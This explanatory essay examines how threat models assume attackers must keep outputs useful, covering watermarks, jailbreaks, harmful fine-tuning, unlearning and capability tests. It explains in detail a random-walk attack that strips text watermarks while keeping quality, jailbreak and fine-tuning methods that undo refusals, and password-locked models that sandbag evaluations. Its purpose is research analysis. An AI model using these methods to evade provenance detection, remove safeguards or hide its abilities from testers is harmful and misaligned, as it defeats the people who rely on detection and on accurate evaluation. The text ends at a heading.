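# The assumption that attackers must keep outputs useful: watermarks, jailbreaks, unlearning and capability tests

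## What does it mean to assume that an attacker must keep the output useful?

A watermark in AI-written text is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but a detector can find. Suppose a student has a language model write an essay, and the model's developer watermarks all its output. The student reworks the essay until the detector no longer finds the watermark, then hands it in. If the essay still earns the grade the original would have, the student has beaten the watermark. Reworking the essay into gibberish could also evade the detector, but the student would gain nothing.

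Many defenses in AI safety rely on that difference. Their designers assume that an attacker wants something from the resulting text, image, answer or model, and that breaking the defense is pointless if the result is useless. The assumption appears in work on watermarks, safeguards against dangerous questions, removing knowledge from models and testing what models can do. It seems reasonable for the student but less obviously so for other attackers. Even the student's case leaves open how good the essay has to be and who decides.

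Text watermarks are now in use. Since December 2, 2026, EU law has required providers of generative AI systems that reached the market before August to mark their output in machine-readable form, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Anthropic had set out by late August how it would mark Claude's text. But Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported that companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. The Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* describes TikTok and YouTube videos that teach students to use "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI-produced text so that it sounds less formulaic.

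### Threat models and the value-preserving adversary

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and researchers judge a defense against it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defense without one is hardly worth testing. An attacker with no limits can win trivially, for instance by corrupting the network's stored parameters, and designers who never state the limits can dismiss any successful attack as not the kind they had in mind. If designers claim robustness only to changes below a certain size, a larger change that fools the system may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defense. Carlini and colleagues also say designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, except for a small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace.

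The hard part is choosing a limit that matches a real attacker. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, programs that label pictures, and allowed the attacker only tiny changes to the pixels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers work under such a rule. They describe someone trying to get an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The stream must remain watchable to keep its audience, but it does not have to look like the original, since viewers put up with cropping, added background or a camera pointed at a television screen. Malware authors have even more freedom, because they can change anything about the program as long as it still does its damage.

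The pirate and the malware author are both value-preserving adversaries, meaning attackers who are assumed to make only changes that leave the output or model useful for their purpose. That purpose determines whether the limit on their changes is tight or very loose. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who must preserve particular content (this boxing match, this person's face) from one who needs only some content of the right kind (any cat).

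Watermark researchers have put the attacker on both sides of that line. *MarkCleaner* (2026), on removing image watermarks, describes an attacker who wants the same picture without its mark, "retaining semantic and visual utility". Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, think the student needs only "another essay that would get the same grade", rather than a faithful rephrasing. This gives the attacker a much wider range of acceptable outputs, so even a watermark that survived every paraphrase could fail against a student who ends up with a different essay.

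### What the attacker wants from each technique

**Text watermarks.** A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed, the program uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly before the model picks one. A secret key can keep the split private. Where many words would do, the nudge favors green ones. Where only one word fits, as "Obama" does after "Barack", it changes almost nothing, so the text suffers little. The detector, which has the key, recreates the lists and counts. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of T tokens by someone ignorant of the lists should contain about γT green ones, and the detector computes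 how far the actual count G lies above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

One sample of watermarked text had 36 tokens. A quarter of the vocabulary was green, so 9 of those tokens would be expected to be green by chance, but 28 were. The probability of this happening by luck is about 6 in 100 trillion.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes that a user who wants to hide where a text came from can paraphrase it and hope that the green count drops. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how much of the text has to change. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, where 500 would be expected by chance. An attacker who knows the lists and alters 200 tokens to do the most damage to the watermark can create at most 400 red ones, because each altered token also changes the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of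 about 6.3, well above a detection threshold of 4. For a long text, the attacker has to replace roughly a quarter of the tokens, and choosing tokens for their color probably makes the writing worse. Usefulness here means the text's quality as a response to its prompt, which matters to whoever wants to use the text as their own.

**Jailbreaks.** Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets past those safeguards, for example by presenting the request as role-play or translating it into another language. The person asking wants a correct and usable answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can stop refusing and still give a wrong answer, which is of no use to that person.

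**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Most people do this for ordinary reasons, but an attacker does it to train away the model's refusals, either on a model whose weights anyone can download or through a company's paid fine-tuning service. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The attacker wants a whole model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent enough to help.

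**Unlearning.** Unlearning originally meant removing one training example from a model so completely that nobody could tell the result from a model that had never seen it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the aim became vaguer with language models. Developers now try to remove a whole subject, such as bioweapons, while keeping neighboring ones, such as virology. The developer wants the model to stay good at everything else, and the attacker wants to recover the removed subject, often by fine-tuning the model again.

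**Capability elicitation.** Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, which helps them decide what safeguards it needs. Elicitation means using prompting, training and other methods to find out the most a model can do. The tester plays the attacker's part, because the full performance that the tester tries to measure would also help someone who later misuses the model. If a test underestimates what the model can do, developers may release it with too few safeguards. One possible cause is sandbagging, where a model conceals its abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Other prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task fully restored it.

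### A limit on the promise, or a price for the attacker

Designers use the assumption in two ways. The first is to limit what they promise. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly degrading the output, and weak if it resists only a listed set of changes. They observe that without the condition about degradation, any arbitrary response would count as a successful removal. The student could then defeat every watermark by handing in unrelated text. Because the definition excludes bad essays, nobody has to show that a bad essay would upset the student. An attack refutes the promise only if it removes the watermark and keeps the quality.

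*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) applies the same rule to models that control robots, where the owner hides a mark in the robot's behavior. In its test, the attacker has the model's weights and the program that checks for the mark. The attacker fine-tunes the model to suppress the mark, while a second term in the training objective keeps the robot's behavior close to the original. The study plots the robot's task success against the strength of the remaining mark, and counts an attack as a removal only if task success is high and the mark is weak.

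The other job is to make a successful attack destroy so much of the model's usefulness that nobody gains from it. The defender accepts that the safeguard may be broken. Sometimes the loss is unplanned. Nikolić and colleagues found that some jailbreaks took away up to 92% of a model's accuracy on mathematics, a loss they named the jailbreak tax. Wang and colleagues try to cause such a loss deliberately, by training a model so that the adjustments that make it better at harmful answers also make it worse at ordinary tasks. In their experiments, such a model stayed mostly harmless after light fine-tuning on harmful data and broke down after heavy fine-tuning.

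This is a claim about incentives, and it needs different evidence. The evidence must show that attackers lose something they want, and that the loss is large even under the best attack available. Attackers can choose their method, so the average loss over many attacks is weak evidence. A 92% loss under one jailbreak protects nobody if another jailbreak causes no loss, and in the same study some attacks, including fine-tuning, preserved most of the model's accuracy.

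### How the assumption can fail

**An attacker can remove a watermark and keep the text useful.** Kirchenbauer and colleagues imagined an attacker who alters a quarter of the words to change their color. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that changes a few words at a time and discards any change that makes the text a worse response to the prompt. Over many steps, the text drifts away from the watermarked version. The attack removed three different text watermarks with minor loss of quality. This kind of failure hurts both kinds of defense, because it breaks a promise within the promise's stated limits and lets the attacker succeed while giving up almost nothing.

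**The defender measures the wrong value.** The pixel limits that Gilmer and colleagues criticized measured how closely a picture matched the original, but the boxing audience cared only about seeing the fight. Rando and colleagues complain that many automated judges of jailbreaks count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. This makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Tests of unlearning can also make unlearning look less effective than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) asks whether a model that answers correctly after fine-tuning has recovered the old knowledge or learned the answers from the fine-tuning itself. A tester who cannot tell which happened may report that unlearning failed when the fine-tuning supplied the knowledge. Errors that make a defense look stronger than it is are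 probably more dangerous, and the obvious example is a misleadingly low score on a capability test.

**The attacker does not need the value.** Somebody who wants dangerous information from a language model "need not maintain the model's general capabilities", in the words of Rando and colleagues, so long as the information comes out. A fine-tuned model that has become useless at school mathematics may still provide it, and then the collapsed mathematics score measures a loss that doesn't matter to the attacker. Other attackers can get the value somewhere else. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have helped the attacker as much as the jailbroken model did. What an attacker could get without breaking the defense is the outside option. The student has one too if some other model writes equally good essays without a watermark. A student who only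 needs to pass can also make edits that lower the essay by a letter grade, which an ambitious classmate would not accept.

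## How is usefulness turned into a formal condition?

Students differ in the edits they can accept, so anyone proving what they can do to a watermark must first define which edits count. Some researchers require the attacker's output to stay close to the original. Others require it to do the same thing or carry the same content, and the loosest rule requires only that it be as good. Each rule generally permits more edits than the one before.

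### A limit on distance

*Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) treats watermarking as a game between a hider and an attacker. The hider slightly changes a picture or recording, called the host, so that it carries a message. The attacker then changes it again to destroy the message. Each player has a distortion limit, which caps the total change they may make. The value of the game is the hiding capacity, which is the most message bits per sample (per pixel, for example) that the hider can reliably get through when both play optimally. Finding the best attack is the same mathematical problem as lossy compression, which discards as much information as possible within a given distortion limit.

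The simplest case to calculate is Gaussian. Each sample of the host is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance σ², and distortion is the average squared change. Call the hider's limit D₁ and the attacker's D₂. When both are small compared with σ², the capacity, as Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, restate it, is approximately

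C ≈ ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂)

The hider gets half a bit through per sample if the hider and the attacker have equal limits, and about 0.16 bits if the attacker's limit is four times the hider's. The host's variance no longer appears in the formula.

A large enough distortion limit lets the attacker erase the picture. Replacing every sample with zero, the host's average value, produces a uniform gray rectangle and causes distortion equal to the variance of the marked signal. The hider can raise that variance by scaling the host up, but only to (σ + √D₁)², where σ² is the host's variance and D₁ is the hider's distortion limit. Once the attacker's limit, D₂, reaches this value, it allows blanking whatever the hider does, and the capacity is zero. (Huo and Xiang print the threshold as σ² + D₁, but their own formula gives the larger value.) With invented values of σ² = 100 and D₁ = 1, the capacity is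 about half a bit per sample when D₂ is 1, about one bit per 1,900 samples when D₂ is 100, and zero when D₂ reaches 121.

The same thing happens with a host made of random bits, where the limit is the share of bits the attacker may flip. If that share is one half, the attacker can set every bit by a coin toss, which makes the result independent of what the hider sent.

In the Gaussian case, the message disappears completely only when the attacker is allowed enough distortion to destroy the picture too. This apparent advantage for the hider depends on the statistics of the host. Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2003), in *Data hiding capacity analysis for real images based on stochastic non-stationary*, measure the attacker's distortion from the unmarked original, so their threshold for zero capacity is σ². They point out that real pictures have low variance in smooth regions and high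 variance in edges and textures, and that under one common model of images the hider should put almost all of the watermark into the high-variance parts. An attacker with a more accurate model of images than the hider's can do more damage to the message within the same distortion limit. They conclude that the real capacity might be much lower than earlier models predicted.

The conclusion also depends on distance being a fair measure of damage. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, a 2026 paper on the same game, still uses this measure and limits the attacker to an expected distortion of at most D₂. *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, by Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, makes distance part of the definition of security. Two objects count as similar if the distance between them is at most δ, and removing a mark means finding an unmarked object that is similar to the marked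 one. The paper compares practical schemes, which have only a secret key, with an ideal scheme that keeps a list of everything anyone has marked and flags any object within δ of an item on the list.

Whether a practical scheme can come close to the ideal depends on the choice of distance. Hopper and colleagues consider random strings of bits, measure distance by the number of bits that differ, and let the marking step change up to δ bits. The attacker picks a random string near the marked copy. The detector should flag strings near the marked copy but not strings near a random unmarked original, and some strings are near both. The detector therefore cannot always be right, and the attacker's chance of either removing a mark or finding an unmarked string that the detector flags is at least 1/2^(δ+1), which is one in four when δ is 1. They also show that a secure scheme exists for a different,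 artificial distance, so there is no general answer to whether secure watermarks are possible. They add that for many applications even identifying the right distance seems difficult.

### The same function

For a computer program, identical behavior is a more natural test of usefulness than distance. A buyer cares what the program does, so a copy that gives the same output for every input is worth as much as the original, even if every line of code is different. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001) defined software watermarking on this basis. The vendor turns a program into a marked program with the same function, and nobody should be able to remove the mark without destroying that function.

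They also showed that such watermarks cannot exist if a cryptographic tool called an *indistinguishability obfuscator* does. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but its code is hard to understand. With an indistinguishability obfuscator, no efficient procedure can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and behavior.

Suppose the vendor marks a program P and sells the marked copy M, which behaves exactly like P. An attacker buys M and runs it through the obfuscator, O. If the detector finds no mark in the result, O(M), the attacker has won, because O(M) still does everything M did. If the detector does find the mark, it must also flag O(P), the obfuscated version of the unmarked original, about equally often, because the detector is an efficient procedure and so cannot tell O(M) from O(P). Those detections in O(P) are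 false positives. The scheme fails in either case, and the attacker needs no key and no knowledge of how the mark works.

By 2015 cryptographers had proposed candidates for such an obfuscator, and the prospects for software watermarks looked poor. *Publicly Verifiable Software Watermarking* (Cohen, Holmgren and Vaikuntanathan, 2015) avoided the problem by slightly relaxing the requirement on the vendor, so that the marked program has to agree with the original on a large fraction of inputs rather than on all of them. M and P are then different functions, so the obfuscator no longer has to make them look alike. The mark can be stored in the program's answers to a few inputs that an attacker cannot identify, and it survives obfuscation because obfuscation preserves those answers. An attacker could change answers at random, but to be confident of changing the right ones would have to change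 so many that the program would work less well.

Under this relaxed rule, Cohen and colleagues built a watermark for a family of pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Marking a function takes a secret key, but anyone can check for the mark. Unlike earlier schemes, theirs does not restrict the kinds of program the attacker can produce. It assumes the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation, the same tool that ruled out exact watermarks. Cohen and colleagues also found pseudorandom functions that nobody can watermark, even in a very weak setting.

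The result shows that a seemingly harmless condition can rule out watermarking. If a vendor promises to leave the function completely unchanged, no mark can survive, but allowing a tiny error makes a surviving mark possible.

Outside cryptography, researchers often replace "same function" with a list of rewrites known to preserve function. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that guess who wrote a piece of code, and programmers who want to avoid recognition. Such a programmer can turn a "for" loop into a "while" loop, swap one printing command for another, or write "true" instead of 1. The threat model lets the programmer apply any number of listed rewrites in any order. The defense converts every program to a standard form before guessing, so that all the versions a programmer can reach through those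 rewrites look identical. The guarantee doesn't cover a programmer who uses a rewrite that keeps the program working but isn't on the list.

### The same content

Essays and pictures don't compute anything, so two versions can't be compared by running them on the same inputs. What an attacker must preserve depends on the people who will read or look at them. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five groups according to what they are allowed to submit.

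The most restricted attacker receives a random example and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. Attackers who must preserve content also start from a given example but may alter it in any way that keeps the content intact, as with the pirated boxing match. Others can build an input from scratch, as long as nobody finds it suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues describe a voicemail or television advertisement that gives commands to a voice assistant while its unsuspecting owner is listening. A content-constrained attacker can also start from scratch but must deliver particular content, as spammers do when they design an image to get an advertisement past a filter. Finally, someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show it anything.

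Audiences also differ in whether they support the attacker. Viewers of the boxing match are on the pirate's side, while a security guard watching for disguises is against the attacker. If someone posts a compromising photograph to harass the person in it, the people who see it are on neither side, but they have to be able to recognize the victim. The same alteration could preserve the attacker's purpose with one audience and defeat it with another, which is hard to express as a single number computed from the file.

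The rule that attackers may make only tiny pixel changes is closest to the most restricted group. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defense papers that used this rule, each adding up the differences between pixels in one of several standard ways. They found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers needed their changes to be undetectable. A less noticeable change may help an attacker by providing deniability or delaying discovery, but an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change will make a visible one.

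Pixel difference is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard for a viewer to notice, yet it produces a large pixel difference for most pictures. A limit loose enough to allow the shift also allows changes that leave the picture looking badly damaged. The information-hiding game has the same problem when distortion is measured as squared error. A one-pixel shift counts as a large distortion even though the picture loses almost none of its value, so if D₂ is chosen to match visible damage, the proof doesn't cover the shift.

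Their other objection is that attackers may have easier methods. Several papers imagined an attacker who adds subtle markings to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. Similarly, two papers on malware defenses allowed only a few changes to the list of features that the detector extracts from a program, a limit that no malware author has to respect.

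One could reply that researchers can at least define and test small changes, while "same content" needs a judge. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there can be good scientific reasons for studying small changes, but they object to papers that present the results as security. Even the simpler measure had been hard to use; later work had shown that 18 proposed defenses were weaker than first reported.

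### Equal quality

The student can change the content too, if the new essay would earn the same grade. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a quality function, Q(x, y), which scores from 0 to 1 how well response y answers prompt x. The function must be able to score any response, including one a person wrote, and must not depend on which model is under attack. Because it takes only the prompt and a single response, it doesn't measure how much the attacker's text differs from the original.

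Let y be the watermarked response and y′ what the attacker makes of it. An attack succeeds if the detector finds no watermark in y′ and y′ is at least as good as y. An attacker breaks the scheme at level ε if, for every prompt,

Pr[ Detect(x, y′) = 0 and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) ] ≥ ε

where Detect(x, y′) is 1 if the detector finds the watermark and 0 if it does not. The probability covers the choice of secret key and the randomness in the model and the attack. The highest ε an attacker can expect is 1 minus the detector's false-positive rate, because a detector that sometimes flags innocent text will sometimes flag a successful rewrite too.

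Read strictly, the definition counts a rewrite that scores 0.849 as a failure if the original scored 0.850. Zhang and colleagues mention a version that tolerates a small loss γ:

Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) − γ

The theorem that no strong watermark is possible under certain assumptions uses the strict version. But γ, the permitted loss in quality, matters a good deal to a defender, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. The ambitious student's γ is close to zero. For the student who only needs to pass, γ is the gap between the model's essay and a passing grade. That gap grows as models write better essays, so a fixed minimum quality describes this student's goal better than a permitted loss does.

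Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, do use a fixed minimum, but for a different quantity. They score how well the attacked text preserves the content of the watermarked text, from 0 to 100%. Their paper also writes this score as Q, so call it S(y, y′) here to keep it apart from the quality of an answer to a prompt. The provider first sets the detector's threshold so that it flags a chosen share of unwatermarked text, for instance 5%. A watermark is then robust at level ε, with a quality floor q̄, against a given attack if

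Pr[ the detector misses y′ and S(y, y′) ≥ q̄ ] ≤ ε

The usefulness floor can considerably change an attack's measured success rate. Diaa and colleagues tested their own watermark, which marks the meaning of short stretches of text rather than the choice of words. They gave one attacker the detector, including its secret key. At the largest search budget, 85.4% of the rewrites escaped detection, but fewer than half of those kept 90% of the content, so the attack succeeded on 39.7% of texts. Counting only evasion would make the watermark look nearly useless against this attacker, but under the definition with a floor it is robust at a level of about 0.4.

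That figure is for one attack with one budget. Diaa and colleagues acknowledge this and describe robustness as a frontier that depends on the attack, the effort and the quality floor. None of their attacks checked the quality of candidate rewrites while running, and they note that an attacker who rejected the bad ones could get a different result. A language model scored the rewrites, and the study didn't check its scores against human readers' judgments. If the model penalizes lost details too heavily, the watermark looks stronger than it is.

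More fundamentally, S measures whether the content stays the same, so an excellent essay that makes a different argument would score below the minimum. Diaa and colleagues also exclude attackers who have a text generator as good as the provider's, because they could write the unwatermarked text directly. That exclusion is reasonable for studying removal, but it leaves out anyone who could get good text another way.

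### One essay under three tests

In an invented example, a teacher asks for 1,000 words on why the Roman Republic fell. A model writes a student a watermarked essay that blames soldiers' loyalty to their generals. The student replaces the argument with one about land and debt, finds new examples, and keeps some of the structure. The new essay differs from the old one in 700 words, and the detector finds no watermark.

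This attack would break a rule that limits changes to 250 words. It would also break a rule that 90% of the content must survive, since a judge puts the new essay at 35%. Under the equal-quality rule, however, the student has removed the watermark, because the teacher gives the new essay 0.86 and would have given the original 0.85. If the teacher had given the new essay 0.80, the attack would have failed the equal-quality rule but passed one that tolerates a loss of 0.05.

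A detector can be provably and completely robust under the distance rule and still be useless against this student, because the proof covers only texts within the limit. If a detector kept a list of every watermarked essay, as in Hopper and colleagues' ideal scheme, and flagged any text within 250 changed words of one on the list, it would catch everyone who stayed inside the limit but always miss the student's essay, which is at 700.

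If a looser usefulness rule permits everything that a stricter one does, a defense that holds under the looser rule also holds under the stricter one, and an attack that succeeds under the stricter rule also succeeds under the looser one. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues proved a related result for their code classifiers. Permitting one more rewrite can never raise the best accuracy their method could reach under attack, and it lowers that accuracy if the rewrite links two groups of programs whose most likely authors differ.

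In practice, each rule can allow outputs that another excludes. Inserting "not" into the essay's main claim changes only one word, which is well within any distance limit, but it reverses the meaning and probably lowers the mark. A distance rule can therefore count a ruined essay as a successful attack. It can also miss a good essay that evaded detection but changed too many words. To carry a result over from one measure to another, a designer has to show that every output allowed by the second is also allowed by the first.

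The table adds three measures that researchers apply to the abilities of a model or the cost of changing it.

| Measure | Who computes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A program that compares the original with the altered copy | Large changes that do no harm, and small ones that ruin the content |
| Same function | A mathematical proof, or a tester who tries sample inputs | Programs that behave slightly differently but are just as useful |
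| Same content | A human reader, or a language model acting as judge | Different content that would serve the attacker equally well |
| Equal quality, Q(x, y) | A teacher or other grader, or a language model asked to grade | Needs of the attacker that the grader does not share |
| Task accuracy | A program with an answer key | Abilities that the test leaves out |
| Rubric score | An expert or a language model with a list of required points | Anything important that is not on the list |
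| Retraining cost | A tester who retrains the model and counts examples, time or money | Cheaper methods that the tester did not try |

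## Can a watermark survive every edit that keeps the text as good?

Under the equal-quality rule, the student may hand in any essay that evades the detector and would get at least the same grade as the original. Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can withstand an attacker who follows this rule and has two particular tools. The proof covers every scheme, including those with a secret key, and the attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the developer used. It does not rule out weak watermarks, which only have to resist a specified list of changes.

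Researchers disagree about whether real attackers have such tools. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tried the attack on three text watermarks and found that it usually failed or made the writing worse.

### The attacker's two tools

The attacker starts with a prompt x and a watermarked response y. One tool is a quality oracle, meaning any way of checking the quality of a candidate output. In the proof, it returns the exact quality score, Q(x, y). It only has to be accurate up to the level at which the model writes, so a judge who cannot tell a very good essay from a brilliant one may still be good enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the watermarked model itself to grade the outputs, since checking work is usually easier than producing it.

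The other tool is a perturbation oracle, which makes a random change to a text. It can be crude. The attacker might blank out a few words and let a small, freely available model fill the gap. For the proof, it is enough that a change to any text leaves it at least as good with some fixed minimum probability p:

Pr[ Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y) ] ≥ p

where P(x, y) is the changed text. If p is 0.1, nine changes in ten may do harm, but the attacker can check each one and throw the harmful ones away.

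The attacker grades the original and then proposes a change. If the new version scores at least as well as the original, the attacker keeps it and changes it again. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another change to the last version kept. Because each new version is compared with the original, it can be worse than the previous one as long as its grade doesn't fall below the original's. The attacker stops after a set number of accepted changes. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or a model that could have written the original unaided.

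### A random walk among good responses

The attack is a random walk on the graph of high-quality responses. The points of this graph are all the possible responses to the prompt that score at least as high as the original, and an arrow runs from one point to another if a single perturbation can turn the first text into the second.

The proof assumes that this graph is irreducible and aperiodic. In an irreducible graph, the walk can get from any good response to any other without passing through a worse one. In an aperiodic graph, the walk isn't locked into a repeating cycle, such as visiting one group of texts on even steps and another on odd steps. When both conditions hold, the probability of the walk being at each response approaches a fixed value, wherever the walk began. Together, these probabilities are called the stationary distribution.

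The mixing time is the number of steps the walk needs to come within some small distance d of the stationary distribution. It grows at most in proportion to

1/(1 − g) × log( 1/(m·d) )

where m is the long-run probability of the least likely response, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the influence of the starting point fades. (In the language of linear algebra, g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities.) Raising g from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the first factor by 100, so a graph can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still take far too long to cross. The logarithm helps the attacker, because getting ten times closer to the stationary distribution costs only a fixed number of extra steps.

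### Why the walk ends at an unmarked text

The limit on the detector's false-positive rate rules out the possibility that every good response carries the mark. Let f be the largest chance that the detector flags a text written without the key. Zhang and colleagues define this chance for a fixed text and a randomly drawn key, and the limit has to hold for every text, because a person might have written any of them.

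If each text is flagged under at most a share f of the keys, then an average key flags at most a share f of the good responses. With f at 1% and a million good responses, that is no more than 10,000. The watermarked model knows the key and picks from those few. The attacker's walk, once it has mixed, picks without regard to the key, because neither tool depends on the key and the starting text no longer has any influence. The chance that the final text escapes detection is therefore at least

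(1 − f)(1 − d)

The attacker can make d as small as they like by taking a longer walk. That leaves 1 − f, the most anyone without the key can expect.

The main theorem guarantees only about half of this, (1 − f)/2, because it assumes the graph is connected only at quality levels from the model's median upward, and about half of the model's responses may fall below that. With f = 1/10, the guaranteed success rate is about 45%. If the graph is also connected at lower levels, the guarantee rises toward 90%. The number of changes the attacker must propose is roughly the mixing time divided by p.

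### An example with ten word choices

Suppose the essay on the Roman Republic has ten places where either of two wordings would do, such as "fell" or "collapsed", and every other word is fixed. The essay then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good versions. The secret key makes one wording green at random in each place. The model writes the version with ten greens, and the detector flags any version with at least nine. One version has ten greens and ten versions have nine, so with a random key, the detector flags any given version with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

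The student's program picks one of the ten places at random and chooses its wording by a coin toss. Half the time it also introduces a mistake, and the student rejects the result, so p is 1/2. After 70 accepted changes, the chance that the program has missed a place is at most 10 × 0.9⁷⁰, about 0.6%. If it has reached all ten, coin tosses have decided every wording, and the essay is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 versions, whatever the key is. The student therefore has at least a 0.989 × 0.994 chance of escaping, or about 98%, after about 140 proposed changes.

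In this graph g is 0.9, and every version is a few steps from every other. Real essays have far more versions, and nobody knows g for their graphs.

### Prompts with only one good answer

A prompt that asks for the solution to a set of equations, in a fixed format, may have only one good answer, so the attacker has no other good answer to move to. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developer cannot watermark such an answer either, because a watermark uses the key to select from many good responses. They conclude that the attacker's assumption probably holds wherever watermarking is possible. They add that the attacker needs less than the developer, because the attack can succeed even if most of the attacker's changes fail.

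This argument is convincing for the extreme case but leaves a gap. Both the watermark and the attack need a prompt to have many good answers, but the attack also needs small edits to connect those answers. If a prompt had a thousand good answers that were all very different, a developer could hide the watermark in the choice among them, and the attacker might be unable to get from one to another through small edits that keep the text good.

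They also argue that progress in AI helps the attacker more than the developer, because a model that can follow more demanding instructions has less room to add a watermark. Suppose a prompt has N good responses, and the attacker adds the condition that the response's hash (a seemingly random number computed from the text) must be so low that only one text in N would qualify. On average one good response remains, and a model that finds it has no freedom left to add a watermark. This is only a thought experiment, since models in 2023 could not work out even simple hash functions, and for an essay N is so large that trial and error would be hopeless.

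In practice, the argument is that better models make better judges and editors. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a summary for a general audience, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) predicted, without proof, that the assumptions would become more likely to hold as AI improved. A model that judges essays well can probably also write them well, and an attacker who has such a model without a watermark doesn't need to remove one from another model's text.

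### Zhang and colleagues' tests

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack with modest tools. They used Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to write watermarked continuations of news articles, by default 200 tokens long, and tested three watermarks. The attack program removed a short run of words, typically six, and used T5-XL, an older and weaker model, to fill the gap. A reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, then compared the new version with the original, and GPT-3.5 or a grammar corrector dealt with obvious errors. GPT-4 judged the final texts but was not used in the attack.

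KGW is the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Unigram is a variant proven robust against a limited number of edits, and EXP leaves the model's choice of words unchanged on average over all keys.

| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.236 | 1.628 | −0.0877 |
| Unigram | 8.210 | 1.456 | −0.0812 |
| EXP | 3.540 | 0.745 | −0.0675 |

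All three averages fell below 1.645, the threshold that flags about 5% of unwatermarked texts. Unigram's proof did not apply, because it covers only texts within a fixed number of edits and the walk exceeded that number.

The last column runs from −1, where GPT-4 always strongly preferred the original, to +1, where it always strongly preferred the attacked text. The values near zero suggest little damage, but a slight preference counted as zero, so a text that GPT-4 found slightly worse every time would have looked undamaged. The averages also cover only the texts from which the attack removed the watermark.

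The final detection score for KGW mostly reflects where the program stopped, because it checked the z-score of each version and stopped once the score dropped below 1.645. A student facing a private detector could not check scores this way. For an attacker without that feedback, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing a fixed share of the words, about 70% in a 500-word text.

The researchers checked that the attacker's tools were weaker than the model under attack. When T5-XL, the gap-filling model, wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 judged the watermarked text much better in every case. T5-XL could not have produced the essays unaided, so the attack relied heavily on the quality check to keep the text good.

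In one example, GPT-4 rated an edited article equal in quality to the original even though ten accepted changes had altered its details. Llama-2 had written about Hakeem Butler, a football player who had supposedly traveled by bus from the middle of Iowa to Indianapolis. By the tenth change, Butler had driven from Iowa City straight down the I-35, a highway that doesn't go to Indianapolis, and a quotation attributed to him was different. The watermark's z-score fell from 7.34 to 4.59 after ten changes and to 2.78 after fifteen. Such errors might not matter to a student with an inattentive teacher, but they probably should matter to someone passing the article off as journalism.

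The attack also worked on two image watermarks. A model repainted random squares, each covering 2% of the picture, for 100 accepted steps. The average p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would score as high, rose from below 0.00002 to 0.059 for one watermark and 0.206 for the other. GPT-4 slightly preferred the originals. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the models that made the pictures.

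### The reply: slow mixing and unreliable judges

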